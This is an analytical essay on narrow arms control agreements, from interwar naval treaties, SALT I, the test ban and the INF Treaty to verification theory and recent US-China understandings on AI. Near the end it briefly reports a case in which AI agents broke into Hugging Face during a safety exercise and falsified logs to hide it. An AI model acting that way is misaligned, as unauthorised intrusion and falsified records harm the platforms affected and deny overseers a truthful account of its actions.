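The large American cruiser programme came after the 1927 Geneva Naval Conference failed to agree a limit on total cruiser tonnage. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, building or authorised, 23 of them heavy. Their planned total was just over 300,000 tons, about the maximum the United States had proposed at Geneva. Simple substitution of cruisers for capped battleships explains this poorly, because the battleship cap was seven years old by then and Congress had been content to leave most of the money unspent. The failure at Geneva seems to have done more to prompt the programme than the lack of a tonnage limit itself.

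The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, and all three could have 52,700 tons of submarines, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. Designers then looked for ways to build more capable ships within these limits. Japan had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, so it built the Mogami class, officially light cruisers, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on hulls that could later take 8-inch ones. Substituting smaller guns was legal, but the ships displaced more than 12,000 tons instead of the supposed 10,000, which was cheating. The US Navy replied with the Brooklyn class, which also put light guns on what was in effect a heavy cruiser's hull.

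Closing the cruiser gap provoked a political backlash in Japan. Japan's admirals had resented the 60% battleship ratio set in 1922, but through the 1920s they could build as many cruisers as they could pay for, and by 1930 they had completed more than the Americans. The 1930 London treaty ended that freedom. It allowed Japan nearly 70% of American strength in the smaller classes combined, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, the ships its navy cared about most. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the treaty through with the emperor's help. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and opponents of the treaty gradually drove its supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

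In December 1934 the Japanese ambassador, Hirosi Saito, gave notice that the Washington treaty would end after 1936. Japan wanted equality, and Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government objected to the system of ratios. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, regretted the decision but conceded in a press release of 29 December 1934 that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan's delegates walked out of the last naval conference on 15 January 1936.

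The freedom to build cruisers may have made the battleship limits bearable, so the wider treaty may have helped destroy the narrow one. But Japan also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and Dingman thinks the whole system depended on international conditions that were friendly in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. By then, governments had also discovered that building warships could revive an economy.

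### SALT I and the extra warheads

The SALT I launcher freeze of 1972 allowed the United States 1,054 land-based missiles and 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,618 and 950, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. (The U.S. Defense Department's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history, gives 744 for the American submarine missiles.)

The American Minuteman III shows how much room the SALT I freeze left for extra warheads. *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* reports that the United States deployed 550 of these missiles, each designed for two or three warheads. The 550 silos could therefore hold up to 1,650 warheads, rather than 550 with single-warhead missiles, without increasing the number of launchers, which SALT I limited.

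But the agreement didn't cause this. Potter (1977) traces the worry about multiple warheads to 1962 and 1963. A U.S. House subcommittee held hearings on them in July and August 1969, and its report already had a section on the "point of no return". The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970, two years before the agreement.

If anything, the reasoning ran the other way. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and the White House feared that it would lose a race in numbers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later called multiple warheads "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). They were a substitute for launchers that Washington didn't want to buy, whether or not a treaty capped them. They were also cheap, and so better value than system B in the example.

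Moscow's motives are harder to separate. The Soviet Union first flight-tested multiple-warhead missiles in 1973, after it had accepted the freeze. The freeze gave Moscow a reason to put more warheads on each missile, but the American multiple-warhead programme had already given it one. The more plausible criticism of SALT I is that it did not ban multiple warheads while a ban could still have prevented the Soviet build-up.

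The Soviet Union then gained more from the omission than the United States, because its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a large increase in warheads on land-based missiles as central to Soviet modernisation, and notes that the United States responded with a massive build-up of its own. SALT II, concluded in 1979, placed only moderate limits on multiple warheads, and it stalled in the Senate.

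### Testing underground

By the usual counts, the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out about 430 nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed such tests. Underground testing stayed legal, and they carried out about 1,300 tests there, the great majority after the treaty. They tested more often in the three decades after the treaty than in the two decades before it.

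The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest example of substitution among the cases here. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew how to test underground when they signed it. The United States had contained a nuclear explosion inside a Nevada mesa in 1957, and the Soviet Union held its first underground test in 1961. Both wanted new warheads and would have kept testing somewhere, and the ban moved all their tests underground.

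Funding and the need for Senate votes both favoured underground testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, and President Kennedy promised one to win over the Senate. This resembles the case in which the budget rises to 130.

Still, the treaty did much of what the public wanted. People were frightened of radioactive fallout, and a well-contained underground test releases very little. The value of s was perhaps 0.8 for a weapon designer, who couldn't use underground tests to study high-altitude explosions, but close to zero for fallout. A single value for s hides this difference between what a state gains from a substitute and what everyone else suffers from it. A narrow treaty can succeed if it pushes states towards a substitute that is useful to them and less harmful to others.

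The test ban did very little to slow the arms race. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that President Eisenhower's officials originally wanted a ban to keep the Soviet Union behind in test data, especially the data needed to make warheads small enough for missiles. The Soviets signed only once they had caught up in atmospheric testing.

### North Korea's other route

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Its one working reactor, at Yongbyon, could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and it was building two much larger ones, which it never finished. North Korea is not known to have separated any plutonium for the next eight years. Some 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs, stayed in storage, monitored by inspectors.

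Meanwhile, North Korea pursued uranium enrichment. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied it with nearly two dozen centrifuges. Most accounts date those transfers to the later 1990s, after the plutonium freeze began, which is consistent with North Korea substituting enrichment for plutonium production. However, the two countries were already trading in missiles before then, and a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to pursue both methods even without a freeze.

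Whether this was substitution depends on how one reads the text. The freeze applied to the Yongbyon reactor and related plants. But North Korea had also undertaken to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas promised to have no enrichment plants, and to remain in the NPT, which required it to declare its nuclear material and facilities to inspectors. A secret enrichment plant would have broken those promises without violating the freeze. The United States therefore regarded enrichment as cheating, although on a narrow reading the text left a gap. North Korea had its own complaint, since the target date for the first reactor it had been promised was 2003 and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

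American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment in October 2002 and said afterwards that it had admitted to the programme. North Korea denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and later reprocessed the fuel rods.

It is still uncertain how far North Korea's enrichment programme had got. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that his agencies had only medium confidence that the programme still existed. It did still exist, and in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

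Uranium enrichment was a slow substitute for the plutonium route that the Agreed Framework had frozen. When the Framework collapsed over the secret enrichment programme, North Korea resumed plutonium production, and the bomb it tested in 2006 used plutonium. Washington had reason to respond to the enrichment programme, which would have produced a bomb eventually. But a gap in an agreement is a weak reason to give up the part that works, at least while the substitute is years from being useful.

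### When the gap is the point

Maurer thinks that American officials often wanted gaps in arms control treaties, whereas the usual account is that the parties left something out because they couldn't agree on it or couldn't verify it. He argues that the officials used treaties to hold the Soviet Union back in fields where it was strong, and raced in fields where the United States led.

SALT I limited missile launchers but left accuracy and multiple warheads unrestricted. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in the number of its nuclear weapons, while American firms were ahead in electronics, computing and precision manufacturing. The agreement therefore restricted an area in which the Soviets were gaining and left the United States free to use its technical lead. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Nixon privately that under the agreement the United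 States could make its missiles more accurate "at a very small price".

The United States also offered to ban multiple warheads, but only if Moscow admitted inspectors, accepted limits on upgrades to its air-defence missiles and dismantled early-warning radars. Arms Control Wonk (2009) argues that the White House knew Moscow would refuse, and wanted it to, because the offer eased pressure from Democrats in Congress who favoured a ban.

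The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, alongside SALT I. Maurer recounts its history in detail in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. The Soviet Union was making quick progress on missile defences, while the US Congress was reluctant to pay for an American system. In August 1969, the Senate approved money for the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird, who had wanted a dozen sites, then began to favour strict limits because a treaty could hold the Soviets to whatever level Congress would fund.

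In 1970, when it seemed Congress might fund more after all, Laird and his deputy regretted the offer. By 1971 the Defense Department wanted four American bases for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each side two. It also permitted testing at specified ranges and did not restrict laboratory research, which suited a government that expected to have the better technology in ten years. The same officials insisted on the withdrawal clause.

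The US Navy had made a similar calculation forty years earlier. Admiral William Pratt, the navy's most influential adviser at London in 1930, accepted a better ratio for Japan partly because he doubted Congress would pay for the full American allowance by 1936. The treaty would slow Japan's shipbuilding while the Americans caught up. In both cases, a government gave up ships or missiles that its legislature was unlikely to fund.

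Other treaties also fit Maurer's pattern. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heavy missiles, a type the United States didn't have. The INF Treaty did not limit sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was strong.

Intentions are the weakest part of the argument. Officials who have to sell a treaty to sceptical senators will stress its advantages, so Laird's public testimony that research on missile defence would go on "vigorously" counts for less than what he told Nixon in private. Governments also rarely have one purpose. Maurer himself shows that the State Department wanted the ABM Treaty because it thought missile defences were dangerous, while the Defense Department wanted it to buy time. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election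 and didn't care about its details. That is hard to reconcile with the conditions on the MIRV offer, unless those conditions were meant to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

It's also odd that the Soviet Union would sign treaties designed to weaken it. Maurer suggests that a leader may need an agreement for domestic reasons, that the two sides may expect different futures, or that each may get an advantage the other values less. In 1922 the Americans won their battleship ratio, and Japan won a promise that the United States would build no new bases in the western Pacific. The early American proposals, which would have frozen an American lead, failed.

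Even a deliberate omission can turn out badly. The United States left multiple warheads (MIRVs) unrestricted because it led in them, and within a decade they had become the centre of American fears about Soviet missiles. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the decision Nixon and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". A lead in a new technology is usually temporary, and a rival that has caught up will have built factories and will want concessions in return for closing them.

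### When a shift makes war more likely

The number of weapons is a poor measure of the danger. A country with a cap on its land-based launchers can still put multiple warheads on its missiles or build missile submarines, but these two options affect a crisis in opposite ways.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and two warheads aimed at a silo will destroy it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 500. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Neither country has added a launcher, but whoever fires first now wins the exchange. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other does.

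The numbers overstate the danger of a first strike because they leave out submarines and bombers. Potter notes that the fear made most sense in 1962 and 1963, when both countries relied on small, vulnerable forces. Once a country has submarines at sea, its enemy can destroy every silo and still expect devastating retaliation. If the parties to SALT I had spent their spare money only on submarines, the same launcher cap would probably have made war less likely. American negotiators pushed for rules that let a country replace land-based missiles with sea-based ones. Maurer sees that as a bid for advantage, since the US Navy was stronger, but it would also have made a first strike less tempting.

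This way of judging weapons assumes that each one either rewards an attacker or protects a defender. Critics doubt this, as did some negotiators. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's chief authority on arms limitation in the 1920s, rejected the idea that any weapon was offensive or defensive by nature, and fought a British proposal to abolish submarines. Cruisers support his view fairly well, since Britain wanted them to protect merchant ships but could also have used them to cut off an enemy's trade.

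*The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out two other ways to judge such shifts. People who blame war on arms makers and their friends in government will dislike nearly all substitution, even into submarines, because it preserves the same firms and budgets. Those who blame aggressive states will look at who gains, and will welcome a shift into fields where a peaceful country leads. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were each equally sure of being the peaceful country.

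The silo arithmetic is still the most useful of the three for a government deciding whether to leave something out of a treaty. Officials can use it without judging who is peaceful, and it depends on things they can estimate, such as accuracy and the number of silos. It would also have shown that leaving out multiple warheads was a mistake in 1969, when the American programme was well advanced and the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

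## Why agreements stay narrow, and what that does to verification

Governments leave some weapons out of a treaty because they want to keep building them, as Washington did with multiple warheads, and others because they can't agree on how to check them. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven, and the two sides never agreed on a full ban. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs, so inspectors would have provided reassurance, but they could also have spied. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

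### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. States' reluctance to limit their arms is usually attributed to fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting a rival look wherever it likes.

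Their model has two states. One may try to arm in secret. The other, its rival, can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces, both of which are expensive, or the two can make a deal. Let k be the cost of a secret attempt to arm, λ the chance that it succeeds, and τ the chance that the rival notices a failed attempt. (A successful attempt reveals itself.) Let S be what the two states save between them by avoiding conflict, and G what the first state would gain by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished. As before, δ is the weight on the next period's payoffs. The first state will comply if

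δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state would lose it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. So a deal needs closer monitoring when a state can arm quickly, or when the new weapon would greatly improve its position. If satellites and spies make τ high enough, the states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, the first state has to let inspectors in.

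Admitting inspectors creates a second requirement, because what they learn may improve the rival's prospects in a war. The value the two states would share in peace must be at least as large as the sum of what the rival could then get by attacking and what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Otherwise, one of them will break the deal.

Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together. A war now would leave the rival with 5 and the first state with 3, but the first state could count on 7 if it managed to arm. A secret attempt to arm lowers the first state's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time, and δ is 0.9. The rival then needs at least a 35% chance of noticing a failed attempt, and its satellites provide only 20%. Inspections can make up the difference, but any improvement they make to the rival's prospects in a war worsens the first state's by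 the same amount.

| What the rival gains in a war from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection the rival needs | Detection the first state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.2 | 46% | 66% | Deal |
| 0.3 | 62% | 50% | No deal |

In the lower rows, the rival could do better in a war, so it demands a larger share of the peace. That leaves less to reward compliance, so the rival needs more detection. Coe and Vaynman show that when inspectors learn nothing militarily useful, as in the top row, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

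### Iraq, warships and silos

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his own life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The security service responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved that service's sites or his palaces.

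This fits the theory, except that in the model both states know how dangerous inspection is for the state that accepts it. American officials mostly didn't understand Saddam's fear and took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. At least part of the failure therefore came from this misreading, and better information about Saddam's motives might have helped even with the same inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring guns. But factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its stocks of war material had run so low that ministers feared France would stop trusting Britain's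 promise to defend it if inspectors published the facts.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the choice of ships over aircraft well, but not why the Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies built cruisers in the same open yards as battleships, and the London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers without any inspections. In the 1920s, Britain and the United States disagreed about how many cruisers each needed, not about how to count them. Verification limits what a treaty can cover, and the parties settle how much of that to include by bargaining.

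In 1964, the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and many American officials didn't want either. By the time of SALT I, satellites had improved and Washington no longer asked for inspectors. Satellites could see silos but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers. The agreement left multiple warheads unrestricted partly because satellites couldn't count them, and partly because Washington wanted to use its technical lead.

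Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The cruiser example suggests that ordinary disagreement caused some of it.

### Weapons with civilian relatives

Almost every weapon resembles some civilian technology, but this makes some weapons much harder to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute the difference to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the two versions look like, how countries develop and deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It affects how much else an inspection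 reveals. Inspectors checking one battleship at a shipyard can learn about every other vessel there, whereas inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's army.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or strictly limited inspections |
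| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern spacecraft: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it.

To test the theory, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all. They split the technologies that changed over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes, and wrote a case study of each. They judged the support for their theory to be strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five.

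None of the 29 cases counts against the theory, but some of the scoring is generous. Hypersonic missiles are hard to tell apart but have few other uses, so the theory predicts modest prospects for an agreement. There is none, and Vaynman and Volpe score the case as neutral because other factors made limits unattractive. The lack of an agreement on motor vehicles counts as strong support, though governments had no apparent reason to want one. The Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement in the dead zone, but it counts as moderate support because it has no verification system.

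Technologies that moved from one cell to another provide better evidence. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites looked different from each other and served few purposes. American officials were confident that they could detect bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted orbital weapons without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would disclose too much.

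Worsening US-Soviet relations do not fully explain why the anti-satellite talks stalled. They had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles that satellites could easily identify.

Long-range missiles are a less convincing example. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the success of SALT I partly to a change in how the Soviet Union based its missiles. By the late 1960s it was putting them in silos, which looked nothing like the launch pads of its space programme. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two changes happened at about the same time, so this case can't show which mattered more.

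### Where to draw the boundary

Each weapon added to a treaty brings new sites to inspect and new secrets to expose. In the numerical example, inspections can add about 0.9 to the rival's prospects in a war before the deal fails. Suppose that checking each of three weapons adds 0.4. A treaty on two of them adds 0.8 and can still work. Including the third raises the total to 1.2, so the whole deal fails, including the limits on the first two, unless the wider treaty saves both states much more money. A weapon that shares a base or factory with one already in the treaty adds less to the total, because inspectors already visit that site.

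Leaving a weapon out of a treaty can also make verification harder. If a treaty bans one missile and allows another that looks the same, a photograph can't show which one it is, so inspectors need closer access. A ban on both would need less inspection. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme case from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They might have been able to verify that ban by espionage alone, but their economies would have lost the use of cars and lorries.

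Negotiators can also choose which stage of production to limit. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are usually large, slow and few. Turning the material into a weapon is a much smaller job that could be done on any of a country's military bases and disguised as tests of conventional explosives. A ban on producing the material is therefore easier to check than a ban on building the weapon. Coe and Vaynman see the same reasoning in the 2015 Iran deal, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

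### Why the INF Treaty banned a whole class

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could easily miss them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either. They nicknamed it "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

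At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed a limit of 100 warheads each on the longer-range missiles of this class, with none in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. That was a minor worry in 1987 because each side kept thousands of nuclear warheads on other weapons. A complete ban also makes cheating much easier to recognise.

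Suppose a country hides ten mobile missiles, and satellites have a 5% chance of photographing each one in any month. Under a ban, one clear photograph proves a violation, and satellites have a 40% chance of getting one within a month and a 95% chance within six months. Under a cap of 100, the ten hidden missiles bring the country's total to 110, and satellites photograph five or six in an average month, all of which could be legal. A ban also prohibits test flights, training and new production, so detecting any of these would reveal a violation.

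The one remaining lookalike was the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union made it at Votkinsk, in the same factory as the banned SS-20, and the first stages of the two missiles were almost identical. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's container and revealed little else. The Americans accepted that some cheating might escape this system. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders stopped opposing inspectors after concluding that their generals feared embarrassment more than any shift in military power.

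By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, thirteen years after it entered into force. After that, the parties had to rely on their own intelligence to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe explain the end date for inspections as a way to limit how long foreigners could observe bases and factories. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, some monitoring was due to outlast the limits on enrichment.

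### The same missile on a ship

The treaty left out missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft. One reason was that the United States was strong in these weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests another, which is that checking them would have taken inspectors aboard vessels full of other secrets.

The omission later made the ban harder to enforce. The treaty allowed a country to test a naval or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The first tests could pass for work on a naval missile, and the later ones for work on a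 short-range missile. Coats thought Russia had expected its permitted missiles to hide the banned one. Russia said the 9M729 could fly only 480 km. It displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, but this could not settle a dispute about range.

Keeping the inspections after 2001 probably wouldn't have prevented this. The inspectors had visited declared sites and monitored one Soviet factory, which made ballistic missiles, but a different manufacturer made the 9M729. American intelligence found the tests without inspectors, but proving them in public was harder. A state that reveals its evidence of cheating may lose the ability to catch the next violation, a problem examined in related research that Coe and Vaynman cite. Washington withheld most of the details for years, so Moscow could keep asking for proof.

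Russia had its own complaint, about an American missile-defence site in Romania that used a launcher adapted from the one that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Washington said the site could not launch Tomahawks. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a version of the Tomahawk from a similar launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 km. The test shows that a country with a permitted naval missile was very close to having a banned one, though it doesn't prove that the Romanian site violated the treaty.

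Donald Trump gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. He cited Russia's 9M729 missile, but American officials also complained about China, which had never been a party. Admiral Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. China had its own reasons for building them, so this wasn't a case of a party replacing banned weapons with unregulated ones. Still, China's missiles made the limits a greater disadvantage for the United States. Russia's violation gave the United States a legal case for leaving, which China's missiles could not have done.

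### Narrow first, or everything at once

Supporters of narrow agreements hope that a small success will lead to a larger one. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, describes their reasoning in *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment*, a collection edited by Albertson (2024). In their view, talks with Russia and China would reveal a common interest in avoiding nuclear war, and leaders would then agree on modest political measures and later on binding treaties. Roberts rejects this because he thinks that Moscow and Beijing don't want the kind of stability Washington has in mind, and that waiting for them to change may do harm. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) similarly puts the question of why adversaries negotiate at all ahead of how to enforce what they agree.

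Another objection is that a narrow deal gives away bargaining power. Joe Biden extended New START in 2021 without conditions. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on talks about Russia's short-range and novel weapons. One of them was Victoria Nuland, who became a senior State Department official under Biden. On this view, the United States gave Russia the limits it wanted and got nothing on the weapons the treaty left out.

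The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington becomes so protective of the arms control process that it is slow to act on violations. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty for almost five years after accusing Russia of violating it. But the United States had no ground-launched missile ready to deploy in those years, so the delay probably did it little harm.

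Whether to hold out for a broad deal depends on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose that a narrow deal is worth 4 to a government and a broad one 10. If the government accepts the narrow deal now, it has a chance q of getting the remaining 6 later. If it holds out, it gets the broad deal with probability p, and if that fails, it can still get the narrow one with probability r. Holding out is better if

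10p + 4r(1 − p) > 4 + 6q.

Let q be 10%. If the narrow deal will certainly still be available, holding out is worthwhile whenever the broad deal has more than a 10% chance. If the narrow deal will disappear, the broad deal needs more than a 46% chance. People who recommend holding out are often assuming, without saying so, that the narrow offer will wait. New START's extension had a deadline, and Russia had already refused the Trump administration's conditions for a short one. (It may only have been waiting for Biden, so one refusal doesn't prove that the price was too high.)

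The case against narrow agreements is stronger if accepting one makes a broader one less likely. The 1963 test ban may have had this effect, because ending most of the fallout also ended much of the public pressure for a full ban, which states took another 33 years to conclude.

A full ban may not have been possible in 1963, though, and demands for perfect verification helped to prevent one. Daley describes an argument about muffling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The technique was real, and opponents of a full ban assumed the most favourable conditions for a cheat and rejected a ban if any possibility of cheating remained. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Measurements could narrow this disagreement, but governments still had to decide how much risk to accept, and anyone who wanted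 no treaty could always demand a lower risk.

The INF talks provide the best evidence that narrowing a deal can help get it signed. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev tied a deal on intermediate-range missiles to cuts in long-range weapons and limits on American missile-defence research, and the summit ended without an agreement. In February 1987 he dropped the link, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. START I followed in 1991 and kept American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant.

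The Soviet side of this history also supports the argument about leverage. The Soviet Union had given up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, and it still wanted limits on American sea-launched cruise missiles. It got only a political declaration alongside START I. The end of the Cold War makes it hard to know how much the INF Treaty contributed to START I, since Gorbachev wanted deep cuts anyway.

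A government that really wants a broad deal usually has good reason to keep the narrow limits while it negotiates, unless those limits are the only thing the other side wants. In February 2026 the United States let New START's limits lapse while asking for a treaty that would include China, and so far it has neither the limits nor the treaty.

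## Narrow agreements on AI: what has been agreed and proposed

The United States and China have reached three understandings on artificial intelligence since November 2024. They cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting AI accidents, and human involvement in military operations. None limits what either country may build. Researchers and at least one company head have proposed limits on AI development, but neither government has taken them up.

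### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so the promise required little concession from either. It covers only the last step and leaves AI free to do almost everything before it. A system could classify a radar signal as a missile, estimate how likely it is that an attack has begun, and draw up a list of responses, as long as the president still made the decision.

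American military planning is already moving in this direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes JADC2, a Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI is central to turning incoming data into information commanders can act on, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to bring in nuclear command and communications. The 2024 understanding allows both this use of AI and the integration of nuclear systems.

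Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command would be unrealistic. He wants China and the United States to also weigh the possible benefits of using it, and to agree on red lines. One red line might be that people must confirm any missile warning from the raw sensor data before it reaches a president. That would restrict far more than the 2024 promise, and each side would have to trust the other to comply.

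### A channel for incidents, without a definition of an incident

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry, reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations. At their Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. This agreement is the seventh of eight items in the official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and is described in three sentences.

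The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses very similar words. The two governments differ mainly over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

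The definition of "superintelligence" could matter for drafting. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people in every field, while the US government now uses it for AI in general, including systems already on sale. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" would ban chatbots under the US government's usage, but under the researchers' usage it would ban something that may not exist yet and that nobody has defined precisely enough to inspect.

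The channel also needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger, an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. To report such an incident, either government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

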